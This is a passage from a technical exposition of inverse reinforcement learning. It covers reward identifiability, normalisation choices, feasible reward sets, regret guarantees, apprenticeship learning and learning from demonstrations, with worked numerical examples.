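Suppose R′ leads to the same policy as R and has soft values V′. Subtracting the equation for R′ from the equation for R cancels the logarithm and leaves a shaping term with Φ = V − V′. Conversely, adding a shaping term to R changes Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action, so the choice probabilities stay the same because the common factor cancels.

Counting free parameters gives the same answer. With 100 states and 5 actions, a reward function consists of 500 numbers. A policy has only 400 free numbers, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The policy therefore leaves 100 numbers undetermined, which are the potentials, one for each state. Rawat and Rust use this count to explain why economists need further assumptions to identify the reward, however much data they have.

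Cao and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the reward up to a constant if it sees the person act on the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. In the traveller example, the shaped reward added 6.1 to both routes at γ = 0.9, so it did not affect the choice between them. At γ = 0.5, the same shaping would add 2.5 + 0.5 · 4 = 4.5 to the route through X and −4.7 + 0.5 · 12 = 1.3 to the route through Y. It could then change the traveller's choice, so the learner could detect it.

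The original theorem for entropy-regularised behaviour covers finite sets of states and actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to continuous ones, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They also distinguish between knowing the policy and seeing only the trajectories it produces. With only trajectories, the reward can additionally take any value on state-action pairs that occur with probability zero. The environment alone determines which pairs these are, because a demonstrator with an entropy bonus gives every action some chance, whatever the reward.

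If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, their result also shows which changes to the weights have no effect on behaviour, and these changes are the same whatever the true weights are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the learner's error in a way that ignores such changes, and prove that the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The learner can thus approach the right class of rewards at a known rate, but it cannot identify the true reward within that class from any number of demonstrations.

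### Choosing one reward from the class

Many algorithms return a single reward, so they need some rule for choosing it. Economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state, the *anchor action*, in advance. In John Rust's model of bus maintenance the anchor is replacing the engine, and the cost of a new engine is an input to the model. Kang shows how the rest follows when the anchor's reward is zero and α = 1:

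1. The ratios of the choice probabilities give the difference in Q between each action and the anchor.
2. The soft values satisfy V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − log π(a₀ | s), where a₀ is the anchor and the average runs over the states it leads to. V is the only unknown, and the equation has exactly one solution.
3. V and the anchor's probability give the anchor's Q, and step 1 then gives every other Q. The reward is R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

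Fixing one reward per state supplies exactly the 100 missing numbers in the example above. There are other ways to supply them. According to Rawat and Rust, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) require instead that some known policy have an expected reward of zero in every state. Skalse and Abate have a formula that produces such a reward. They choose any policy π, compute its value function V^π under R, and replace R by

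E[R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′) − V^π(s)].

The new reward differs from R only by shaping and redistribution, and it averages zero in each state under π. The anchor rule is the special case in which π always takes the anchor action.

A third choice is to set the reward equal to log π(a | s). Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator because it fits the observed policy perfectly and needs no planning. It is the reward in the class that gives every state a soft value of zero. If a driver turns off the motorway to buy petrol, then under this reward the turn itself is pleasant and the petrol has no later value.

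Suppose the person at the original two-door junction goes left 73 per cent of the time. With α = 1, the rules give the following rewards.

| Rule | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, R1 | 2 | 1 |
| Anchor: the right door is worth 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero on average for a coin toss | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Logarithm of the choice probability | −0.31 | −1.31 |

Every row has a gap of 1, so every row predicts the same behaviour at this junction.

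The sources disagree about how much an anchor assumes. Kang calls it "a normalization, not a restriction", because every class contains a reward that satisfies it, so it rules out no behaviour. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor yields wrong rewards and possibly wrong predictions, even when the model fits the data perfectly. Both points are correct. The anchor fits every possible policy, so no observed policy can show that it is wrong. Suppose the person at the junction gets a new option, to walk away for a reward known to be 1.5. Under R1 the left door is still better, at 2. The anchored reward puts the left door at 1, so a learner using it would recommend walking away, which yields 0.5 less than the left door under R1.

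Researchers have also tried to learn the potential instead of fixing it. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, a classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's transitions from those of the learner's current policy, while the policy learns to make them harder to tell apart. The classifier's score for a transition from s to s′ has the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). The aim is for g to become the reward and h the potential.

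In Kang's analysis, if transitions are deterministic and training fully succeeds, the score equals log π(a | s), which the choice probabilities already determine. The score can be divided uniquely into a reward and a potential only if the reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic, the states are suitably connected with data to cover them, and training reaches its exact equilibrium.

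Unlike an anchor, the condition that the reward depends only on the state can be false in ways that show up in behaviour. With 100 states, such a reward has only 100 numbers, far too few to produce every possible policy. The condition helps identify the reward only if the actions lead to sufficiently different places. If all actions in a state had the same consequences, the person's choices there would give no evidence of where they wanted to go.

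A reward that ignores actions is implausible for many economic questions, because actions have prices. Rawat and Rust describe how Lee and colleagues (2026) handled this in a study of people reading serialised fiction. Readers can always stop, so the researchers set the reward for stopping to zero and used the adversarial method to estimate the reward for reading on. This restores the economists' anchor assumption, which there is at least some reason to believe in this setting.

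### Keeping every compatible reward

A learner can also keep every reward function that would produce the observed policy under the assumed behavioural model, rather than choosing one. These functions form the *feasible reward set*. If the model is right and the learner knows the policy exactly, the set is certain to contain the true reward, whereas a single reward chosen by normalisation may not be the true one.

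At the two-door junction, let A and B be the rewards of the two outcomes. If an optimal person always goes left, the behaviour fits any rewards with A ≥ B, which is half of the plane of possible pairs. If a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 goes left 73 per cent of the time, the behaviour fits only rewards on the line A − B = 1. The reward of C can be anything in both cases.

For an optimal demonstrator in a larger environment, a reward R belongs to the set if some function ψ satisfies

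E[R(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

for every action, with equality for the actions that the person takes. This is the condition for sharing optimal policies, except that actions the person never takes may now reach equality too. R0 always satisfies it, with ψ equal to zero everywhere. All the constraints are linear in R and ψ, so a computer can test whether a given reward belongs to the set by solving a linear programme. With an entropy bonus, the set has an even simpler form, α log π(a | s) plus every possible shaping term.

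The set lets the learner separate what the evidence supports from what a normalisation added. Every reward on the line A − B = 1 implies that the loss from going right is exactly 1. In the half-plane, the loss could be anything from zero upwards, so the evidence supports the choice of door but not the size of the loss. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who show that some predictions about new policies or circumstances hold for every compatible reward, so an economist can make them without defending any particular anchor.

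With finite data the learner has to estimate the policy, so the boundaries of the set become uncertain. If a Boltzmann-rational person goes left in 73 of 100 visits, the best estimate of the gap between A and B is still about 1, but a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.55 to 1.44, which widens the line into a strip. More visits would narrow the strip but never shorten it, because adding the same amount to A and B leaves the person's choices unchanged.

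If one action is best under every reward in the feasible set, the learner can choose that action. Otherwise, the learner needs a further rule, such as guarding against the worst case or averaging over the possible rewards.

### An equivalence holds for one environment and one model

If the learned reward ranks all policies as the true reward does, then the best policy under the learned reward has no regret under the true one. The learner can also compare any two policies correctly, including policies nobody has tried. Skalse and Abate show that, under two conditions, data from either kind of noisy demonstrator is enough to recover this ranking in the limit.

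One assumption is that the person behaves as modelled. A mistake about β alone would only rescale the learned reward, but other mistakes about the person can distort the ranking, sometimes badly.

The other condition is that the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. R1 and R3 rank all policies alike at the rebuilt junction, where the left door leads to A or B with equal probability. A learner that settled on R3 there would fully meet the second standard. If someone restored the original doors, so that left led to A and right to B, the same learner would go right, with a regret of 1.

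## Acting as the true reward would, without knowing it

The third standard for value learning applies only to the learner's policy, which must come to have no regret, or vanishing regret, under the true reward. The learner may settle on any reward, or on none. The label *pragmatic reliability* for this standard is not an established term, but researchers have proved guarantees of this kind under other names, such as apprenticeship learning.

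### Three grades of reliability

The designer has to specify where a guarantee holds. A *possible world* consists of a true reward and a source of evidence about it, such as a demonstrator who acts on that reward. The designer assumes that the actual world is in some class of possible worlds, and the learner has to succeed in all of them, so a larger class makes the guarantee harder to achieve. The designer also names a *target environment*, in which the learner will act. At the junction with two doors, the class might contain three worlds, one for each reward that an optimal person could have (R1, R2 or R0), and the target environment might be the junction itself.

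After n observations the learner has a policy πₙ. Its reliability can have three grades:

- *Finitely many mistakes.* For every world in the class and every data stream that the world allows, there is a time after which πₙ always has zero regret.
- *Vanishing regret.* For every world in the class, the regret of πₙ tends to zero as n grows. Some theorems bound the average regret over all rounds instead.
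- *Small regret with high probability.* For every ε and δ above zero there is a number n such that, in every world in the class, a learner with at least n observations has a regret of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The finite-mistakes grade works like identification in the limit, with an optimal policy in place of the true hypothesis, and it sets no deadline. The high-probability grade sets a deadline but allows a small loss and a small chance of a larger one. A learner that makes finitely many mistakes also has vanishing regret, but a learner that randomises can have vanishing regret and still make infinitely many mistakes. For example, if it goes left with probability 1 − 1/n, its regret under R1 is 1/n, which approaches zero but never reaches it.

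### When zero regret is possible

Suppose there are finitely many candidate rewards in a finite environment. A learner can reach zero regret in the limit, whichever candidate is true, if and only if every set of indistinguishable rewards has a policy that is optimal for all of them in the target environment.

The condition is also necessary. Suppose no single policy is optimal for every reward in some set of indistinguishable rewards. The learner gets the same evidence under all of them, so it produces the same policies, each of which is suboptimal for at least one reward in the set. Because the set is finite, the learner's policy is suboptimal infinitely often for at least one of its rewards. Regret does not even vanish, because the worst regret in the set never falls below a fixed positive amount.

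The condition is also sufficient. If the demonstrator is noisy, the learner can compare the observed frequencies of actions with those that each candidate predicts. With probability 1 it eventually settles on the right set of indistinguishable rewards, and can then follow the policy they share. If the demonstrator is optimal, the condition must apply to each stream separately, because one reward may allow many streams. For example, R0 allows the stream in which the person always goes left, but also streams that R1 rules out. All the rewards that allow a given stream must share an optimal policy. Every candidate that does not allow the stream eventually conflicts with an observed choice.

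The second standard requires more than this. R1 and R0 have different sets of optimal policies, but the sets overlap, so a learner that goes left has zero regret under either reward.

Even if every two candidate rewards share an optimal policy, there may be no policy that is optimal under all of them. Suppose a learner knows that two of three doors are worth 1 and the other is worth 0, but not which is which. There are three candidate rewards, and any two of them share a good door, but no door is good under all three. A learner that picks a door at random has an expected regret of one third under each candidate, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

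The condition always holds if the learner acts in the same environment where it watched an optimal person and has seen what the person does in every state that matters, because the person's policy is then optimal under every reward that fits the behaviour. The condition can fail when the learner has seen only some of those states, when the person makes mistakes, or when the target environment offers something new, such as a third door.

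A learner can look for a shared optimal policy by guarding against the worst case. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose maximising performance under the worst reward in the feasible set, instead of trusting whichever reward an algorithm returns. The result can depend on whether performance is measured by value or by regret. If R1 and R0 are both possible, going left is worth 2 or 0 and going right is worth 1 or 0. The lowest value is 0 for both doors, so maximising it doesn't favour either. The largest regret is 0 for going left and 1 for going right, so minimising it favours left. Minimising the largest regret finds a shared optimal policy whenever one exists, because only such a policy has a largest regret of zero.

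### Choosing a reward first can fail

Many algorithms first pick a reward that fits the data and then optimise it. At the junction, such a learner may pick R0 and choose between the doors at random forever. Preferring the reward with the fewest optimal actions would solve this problem, but not every similar one. Suppose a person facing doors A, B and C always takes B, and two rewards fit this behaviour. One ties A and B for best, and the other ties B and C. A learner that picks one of these rewards may take a door that is wrong under the other, although B is optimal under both.

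Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, prove that maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method, can fail in the same way. The learner is shown one correct answer to each of a set of questions and must then answer new questions. A question may have many correct answers, and the learner can give any of them. In their example, every question has the possible answers 0 and 1. One candidate reward accepts only 0, and the other accepts both. If the first is the true reward, every demonstrated answer is 0, which fits both candidates. Maximum likelihood chooses the policy that makes the observed answers most probable. On an unseen question, it can only follow some reward that fits the demonstrations, so it may answer 1, which is wrong. For any number of demonstrations, the set of possible questions can be so large that nearly every new question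 is unseen and nearly every answer may be wrong.

Joshi and colleagues show that the method can still fail when it is restricted to policies that choose evenly among all the answers a reward accepts. Suppose the true reward accepts 101 of 200 possible answers, a false one accepts 100, and they share only one answer. If the demonstrator always gives that answer, the false reward fits slightly better, because it gives the answer a probability of 1/100 instead of 1/101. The learner then chooses evenly among the 100 answers the false reward accepts and is correct 1 per cent of the time. More data only strengthen the learner's preference for the false reward.

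Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, give an example in which no yes-or-no reward learned in advance helps much. A language model proposes responses to a prompt, and the learner has to select a good one. The possible responses are numbered, and those up to some threshold are good, but the threshold varies unpredictably from prompt to prompt. Suppose the model proposes two neighbouring responses, one on each side of the threshold. With many possible responses, a yes-or-no reward fixed in advance does little better than a coin toss on a new prompt. But the learner can always select correctly by taking the lower-numbered response, since good responses always have lower numbers than bad ones. A score that falls as the number rises would also select correctly, though it is not the true reward. Hanneke and colleagues leave open how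 much real-valued scores can help in general.

### Apprenticeship learning

The best-known method for acting well under an unknown reward comes from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). Abbeel and Ng observed that competent drivers cannot write down how much weight they give to safe distances, speed and staying in their lane, but that listing the relevant features is easier. They therefore assume that the reward in a state is a weighted sum of k known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where each feature lies between 0 and 1 and only the weights w are unknown.

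The value of a policy then depends only on its *feature expectations*, the discounted amount of each feature that it can expect to collect:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ],  V(π) = w · μ(π)

Suppose the features record whether a car is in the middle lane or the right lane, and γ = 0.9. Always driving in the middle lane gives feature expectations of (10, 0), and always driving in the right lane gives (0, 10). An expert who picks a lane at random at every step has feature expectations of (5, 5). A learner can match these by tossing a coin at the start of each trip and staying in the chosen lane. If the reward weights are 0.3 and 0.7, the expert's and the learner's policies are both worth 5. The two policies would also have equal value under any other weights, so the learner can match the expert's value without knowing the weights.

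Approximate matching is enough. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, then

|V(π) − V(π_E)| ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖,

where π_E is the expert's policy and the right-hand side is the ordinary distance between the two vectors. The algorithm reduces this distance step by step:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin.
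3. Stop if the margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the policies on the list has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. The learner draws one policy from this mixture at the start and follows it throughout. The mixture's value is within ε of the expert's for all permitted weights, including the true ones.

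The weights found in step 2 need not resemble the true ones, although the step looks like inverse reinforcement learning. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes these weights as a classifier that can distinguish the expert from every policy found so far. The algorithm optimizes each new policy to pass for the expert under the latest classifier, and stops when no classifier can separate the expert from all the policies found by more than ε. Abbeel and Ng stress that their guarantee depends on matching the feature expectations, not on recovering the reward.

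They prove that the number of rounds is at most of order k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)). The expert's feature expectations have to be estimated from demonstrations, and with probability at least 1 − δ the guarantee holds if their number m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

With 15 features, 95 per cent confidence and a permitted loss of one tenth of the largest possible value, this comes to about 19,200 demonstrations. If a weighted sum of the features only approximates the reward, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest approximation error.

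Far fewer demonstrations were enough in the experiments. One used a grid of 128 by 128 cells in which a few regions carried rewards and 30 per cent of moves did not go as intended. The learner came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations. In another, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, such as avoiding collisions or hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced every style, though a person chose the final policy from those it had found. When the driver aimed for other cars, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the driver and 0.133 for the learner. Nobody had specified a true reward for these styles, so the experiment could show that the learner drove like the researcher but could not measure regret.

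### Doing better than the expert

Because the bound limits the learner's value from both sides, the learner will do almost as well as the expert but "also almost as badly", as Syed and Schapire pointed out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). If a driver hits other cars out of clumsiness, a learner that matches the driver's features will hit them too.

Syed and Schapire removed the upper limit by treating the problem as a game. The learner picks a mixture of policies ψ, and an opponent picks the weights that make the learner look worst compared with the expert. The value of the game is

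v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w · μ(ψ) − w · μ(π_E) ],

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. This value is never negative. If the opponent had to commit to weights first, the learner could answer with the optimal policy for them, which is at least as good as the expert's. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the order of moves does not change the value of the game.

The value can be positive. Suppose the expert's feature expectations are (4, 3) and another policy achieves (6, 5). That policy is better by exactly 2 under any permitted weights, so the learner can adopt it without knowing them. Given enough demonstrations and rounds, the algorithm returns a mixture with

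V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. It begins with equal weights on all features. In each round it computes the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares least well with the expert. The number of rounds grows with log k, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k log k.

The gain comes entirely from knowing that every feature is good. A designer who does not know whether a feature is good or bad can include both it and its negative. But if every feature is paired with its negative, the opponent can always choose the version that puts the learner at a disadvantage. The value of the game is then zero, and the learner is again guaranteed only to match the expert. The same algorithm can also run without an expert, and then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value.

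### Learning from correct answers

Joshi and colleagues assume only that the reward belongs to a known finite class of functions, which need not be weighted sums of features. They make no assumption about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers, and their bounds do not depend on how many correct answers there are. They study single questions instead of long sequences of actions, but note that a whole action sequence can count as a single answer if the environment is deterministic.

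A simple learner gives the answer that is correct under the most remaining rewards, then discards every reward under which the demonstrator's answer is wrong. If some answer is correct under all the remaining rewards, the learner gives such an answer and cannot be wrong. Otherwise, the demonstration eliminates at least one reward. The learner therefore makes at most N − 1 mistakes with N candidate rewards, and in the worst case the number of mistakes grows in proportion to N.

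Joshi and colleagues reduce this to log₂ N. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. Every reward starts with a weight of 1, and the learner gives the answer whose supporters have the most weight in total. When the demonstrator's answer arrives, the learner

- sets the weight of every reward that rejects the demonstration to zero,
- leaves the weight of every reward that accepts both answers as it was, and
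- doubles the weight of every reward that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own answer.

Suppose three rewards, each with weight 1, accept the answers {a}, {a, b} and {b}. Each answer then has a total weight of 2, and the learner says a. If the demonstrator then says b, the weights become 0, 1 and 2. The learner does not find out whether a was also correct, but it now gives more weight to the reward under which a is wrong.

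The learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrator's, so doubling never adds more weight than elimination removes, and the total never rises above N. The true reward is never eliminated, and its weight doubles with each mistake, reaching 2ᴹ after M mistakes. This weight cannot exceed the total, so 2ᴹ ≤ N.

This is the finite-mistakes grade, with a bound on the number of mistakes but not on when the last one occurs. Joshi and colleagues also prove results of the other two grades. If rewards can take any value between 0 and 1 and the demonstrator may be imperfect, they replace the doubling and elimination with gentler adjustments. With a suitable step size, the learner's total shortfall behind the demonstrator over T questions is at most of order √(T log N), so the average shortfall vanishes. If the questions are random draws and all m demonstrations are optimal, then with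 probability at least 1 − δ

regret ≤ (16 log N + 12 log(2/δ)) / m.

For a million candidates and 95 per cent confidence, several thousand demonstrations bring the regret below 0.05. To get this result, the learner goes through the demonstrations once, keeps the policy it had at each step, and answers each new question with one of these policies, chosen at random.

If a neural network with P parameters of 32 bits each computes the reward, log₂ N is at most 32P, so the number of demonstrations need only grow in proportion to the size of the network. Computation is a much bigger obstacle, because a direct implementation stores a weight for every candidate, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with P. The theorem therefore shows that the demonstrations contain enough information, but it does not provide a practical way to train a large model.

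### When some mistakes are unavoidable

All these guarantees assume that the true reward belongs, at least approximately, to a known class. *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities* (Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption and allows any reward between 0 and 1. Instead, it restricts the learner to a given class of decision rules, such as linear classifiers. The learner aims to find the best rule in that class, even if every rule in it makes some mistakes.

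When every available rule makes some mistakes, knowing the correct decisions may not be enough to choose the best rule. In one example, the inputs form three equally common clusters, and the two available rules each misclassify a different cluster. The data include the right decision for every input, but not which mistake is worse. For a car's vision system, for instance, misreading a stop sign is worse than misreading a postbox.

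The common-policy condition can fail even when two rewards have the same best decision for every input, because they can differ in how much each mistake matters. A rule that made no mistakes would be optimal for both, but the learner in this case has no such rule. The condition therefore has to refer to the policies the learner can follow. Bhatia and colleagues prove that learning from correct decisions, or from comparisons of two decisions for the same input, can leave a loss that no amount of data removes.

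Their remedy is to ask about several inputs at once. A *k-comparison* presents a person with k inputs and two lists of decisions, and asks which list is better overall. In the example with three clusters, one question about two inputs reveals which mistake is worse. In general, if the person answers without error, the loss compared with the best available rule is at most

(a term for the limited number of inputs) + O(1/k) × (the share of sampled inputs that the best rule gets wrong).

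The second term disappears if some available rule gets every sampled input right. The learner needs on the order of n log k questions for n sampled inputs and has to estimate the rewards only at those inputs. Larger comparisons give better results but are harder to answer, and Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that people's answers may become noisier or more biased as k grows.

### The alignment dimension

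The bounds of Joshi and colleagues don't cover infinite classes of rewards. Hanneke and colleagues determine which classes, finite or infinite, are learnable for a related problem. In this problem, a reference model produces a good response to each prompt with probability at least some constant c. During training, the learner sees several responses per prompt, each labeled as good or not. It must then select a good response from a fresh batch. Rewards are either 0 or 1, and the true reward belongs to the class.

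The answer depends on how many independent choices between two responses the class leaves open. The class *shatters* a set of triples, each consisting of a prompt and two responses to it, if for every choice of one winner per triple, some reward in the class accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. The *alignment dimension* is the largest d for which the class shatters some set of d triples, or infinity if there is no largest d. Hanneke and colleagues prove that this dimension is finite if and only if the learner can achieve small error with high probability from a finite number of examples that does not depend on which reward is true.

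A class can have infinitely many rewards and a dimension of zero. Suppose one response is good for every prompt, and another is good for some prompts and bad for others in an arbitrary pattern. The learner cannot learn the pattern, but it can choose the first response whenever it is available and the second only when it is the sole option. A dimension of zero is also connected to the common-policy condition, because it means that no two rewards disagree about which of two responses is the only good one. The sets of responses that different rewards count as good for a prompt must therefore be nested. If there are finitely many responses and each reward accepts at least one, the responses in the smallest set are good under every reward.

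When the dimension is positive, the learner may have to act before the remaining rewards agree. In another example from the paper, the same response is reliably good for every prompt except one, and the learner does not know which prompt is the exception. For any unseen prompt, there may be no response that is good under all the remaining rewards, so a learner that requires one cannot choose. A learner that gives the usual response except where the data show it to be bad errs on at most one prompt. The data will probably reveal that prompt if it is common, and the mistake will seldom occur if it is rare.

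The general method learns to compare responses in pairs, then runs a tournament and picks the response with the most wins. Suppose the batch has b bad responses and the learner judges every pair of a good and a bad response correctly. Each good response then wins at least b times. A bad one can beat only the other b − 1 bad ones, so the overall winner is good. If the reference model is right with probability c and the permitted error is ε, a batch of (1/c) log(2/ε) responses is large enough. For c = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, that is 19 responses. With batches of size k, the method needs k²(d + log(1/δ))/ε training prompts, up to logarithmic factors.

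If the dimension is infinite, no finite number of examples is enough. Suppose there are infinitely many prompts, each with one good and one bad response, and knowing the good response to one prompt gives no information about the others. Labels for every prompt would identify the true reward, but any finite sample leaves the good response unknown for most prompts. For infinite classes, a shared optimal policy in the limit is therefore not enough for the high-probability grade.

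### What copying achieves

A learner can sometimes reach the same standard without any notion of reward. At the junction, a learner that copies an optimal person goes left. Joshi and colleagues prove a guarantee for larger problems. If the demonstrator is optimal and belongs to a known class of K policies, maximum likelihood has regret of at most 6 log(2K/δ)/m with probability at least 1 − δ. It achieves this by reproducing the demonstrator's whole distribution of answers.

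Matching the demonstrator's distribution of answers can be much harder than answering well. If every answer to every question is correct, any learner succeeds without data, but it cannot learn from any amount of data which answers a particular demonstrator would give to unseen questions. Joshi and colleagues also show that, for optimal demonstrators, assuming a small class of rewards is a strictly weaker assumption than assuming a small class of policies. For each policy in the class, one can define a reward that accepts exactly the answers the policy sometimes gives. The resulting reward class is no larger than the policy class, and a learner that does well on it also does well under the true reward.

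Copying also has trouble in states the demonstrator never visited. In Abbeel and Ng's grid, a learner that copied the expert's move wherever it had seen one, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations than the apprenticeship algorithm. The reward took only 64 numbers to describe, but the policy had to cover more than 16,000 cells.

Copying can't outperform the demonstrator except by luck. A perfect copy of the noisy person who goes left 73 per cent of the time has an expected regret of 0.27 under R1, however long it watches. A learner that treats the person's turns to the right as mistakes infers that left is better, always goes left and has no regret. It can do this without knowing the reward of C, or even the size of the gap between A and B, but its assumption about the person must be correct. If the person sometimes had a reason to go right, such as meeting a friend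 there, the copy would serve them better.

The other ways of outperforming a demonstrator also use information that the demonstrations do not contain. Syed and Schapire tell their learner which features are good, and Hanneke and colleagues give theirs labels for good and bad responses. A learner that has only demonstrations, and no assumption about their errors, cannot tell a mistake from a preference.

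### Hard choices

The standard presupposes a true reward, but Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that for some choices there isn't one. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. The student found neither option better, and they were not equally good either. If they had been, a slight improvement to one would have settled the matter, but being able to contribute a little more to the fight would not have made the choice any easier.

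Philosophers call such options *incommensurable*. A reward function gives every option a number, so for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. So no single reward function can represent the student's preferences, and the regret of his choice is undefined. Wang applies this objection to any system that combines several objectives into one score. For instance, choosing an allocation rule for donor livers means weighing total deaths against fair access between regions, and a formula that ranks the candidates already fixes that trade-off.

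One reply is that the options have a true ranking that the student doesn't know. Hard choices would then be ordinary uncertainty, and the theory would apply unchanged. Wang notes that some philosophers hold this view, known as epistemicism, but most in the field reject it. On the majority view, the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict every consequence.

It seems more promising to represent the person by a set of rewards, one for each way of weighing the values that they would find acceptable. Let F be joining the fight, F+ the same with a slightly larger contribution, and M staying with the mother:

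| Weighing | F | F+ | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the fight | 2 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Favours the mother | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |

F+ is better than F under both rewards, but neither has a settled ranking against M, as the small improvement test requires. No option is best under both rewards, so the common-policy condition fails and no option has zero regret under both. More evidence would not help, because no further fact determines which row is correct. The learner can still meet the weaker standard of never choosing an option that is worse than some alternative under every acceptable reward. This rules out F whenever F+ is available. When all acceptable rewards share an optimal policy, the original standard applies.

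Wang's criticism of *Pareto optimisation*, which keeps every option that no other option beats on all objectives, shows why the set of rewards must be limited. Pareto optimisation would keep both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because the cake is better in one respect. No acceptable weighing would favour the cake, so a suitable set of rewards settles that choice. But someone has to decide which weighings are acceptable, and behaviour may not reveal them. A person who faces a hard choice repeatedly and goes each way half the time looks just like someone who finds the options equal. To tell the two apart, the learner would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the choices shift, and a small shift would be hard to detect in noisy behaviour.

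The set of rewards also does not determine which option to choose when several remain. Wang accepts that picking arbitrarily is appropriate for a minor choice, such as a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona. For a choice like the student's, a coin toss seems wrong, and people often deliberate until they form a new preference. A machine could hand these decisions back to the person, but Wang argues that human oversight is not enough in many settings, and explores using an ensemble of systems instead. On Wang's account, even a machine that recognised hard choices would lack the autonomy to resolve them by changing its own objectives. It is unclear whether people should want it to have that autonomy.

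## Acting well across a sequence of tasks

A learner that works for someone usually faces different choices over time. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) describes a person's working day, which includes getting coffee, driving to work and dealing with colleagues. Each task has its own goal, but the person brings the same concerns to all of them, such as staying healthy, being financially secure and not breaking the law. The learner therefore has to act well in many environments under a single unknown reward. At the junction with two doors, it could ignore the value of C, but it may later enter a building where C is one of the options.

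### Rewards that agree in every environment

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) asked which rewards lead to the same behaviour everywhere. They consider rewards on states, so that R(s) is what the agent receives on arriving in s. Two such rewards are *behaviourally equivalent* if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. Amin and Singh prove that R and R′ are equivalent if and only if there are a positive number α and a constant c such that, for every state s,

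R′(s) = αR(s) + c.

For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states are equivalent, because subtracting 1 from the first and dividing by 3 gives the second. The formula omits potential shaping because a shaped reward normally depends on both the state the agent leaves and the one it enters, so it is no longer a reward on states.

Amin and Singh call the ambiguity between equivalent rewards *representational* and consider it superficial. The ambiguity is *experimental* if two rewards are not equivalent but fit the same behaviour in the environments observed so far, and observing behaviour in another environment can remove it. The ambiguity between R1 and R2, which differ only in the value of C, is experimental.

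The 2017 paper leaves even less ambiguity about the unknown reward. In its setting, a task consists of an environment and a known task reward, and the person maximises the sum of the task reward and their own unknown reward. Two unknown rewards lead to the same optimal policies in all such tasks if and only if they differ by a constant. Scaling the unknown reward can now change the optimal policy because the task reward is not scaled with it. If a task adds 1.5 to the reward of B, a person with the reward R1 goes right, since B is now worth 2.5 and A only 2. If we double R1, A is worth 4 and B 3.5, so the person goes left.

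### An environment for every disagreement

To prove that no other ambiguity remains in the 2016 setting, Amin and Singh first rescale each non-constant reward so that its worst state is worth 0 and its best state is worth 1. This makes equivalent rewards identical. If two rewards still differ after rescaling, one can build an environment where their optimal policies differ.

R1 assigns 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C, which are rescaled to 1, 0.5 and 0. A rival reward, R4, assigns 2, 0.5 and 0, which are rescaled to 1, 0.25 and 0. Both rank the outcomes in the same order, so a choice between two certain outcomes can't distinguish them. But we can offer a choice between B for certain and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of C. On the new scale, the gamble is worth 0.4 under both rewards, while B is worth 0.5 under R1 and 0.25 under R4. A person with R1 therefore takes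 B, and a person with R4 takes the gamble. Any other probability of A between 0.25 and 0.5 would also work. If the rewards disagree about which states are worst or best, a direct choice between two of those states is enough to distinguish them.

This shows that the sets of optimal policies differ, but a learner can still avoid regret if the sets overlap. For example, suppose the rewards for outcomes A, B and C are either (1, 0, 0) or (1, 0.5, 0). B and C are equally good under the first reward and B is better under the second, so in a choice between them, taking B is optimal under both. No option is optimal under both if the choice is instead between B and a gamble that gives A with 25 per cent probability and C otherwise. The gamble is better under the first reward, and B is better under the second. Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, implies that such a pair of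 options exists for any two non-constant rewards that are not equivalent.

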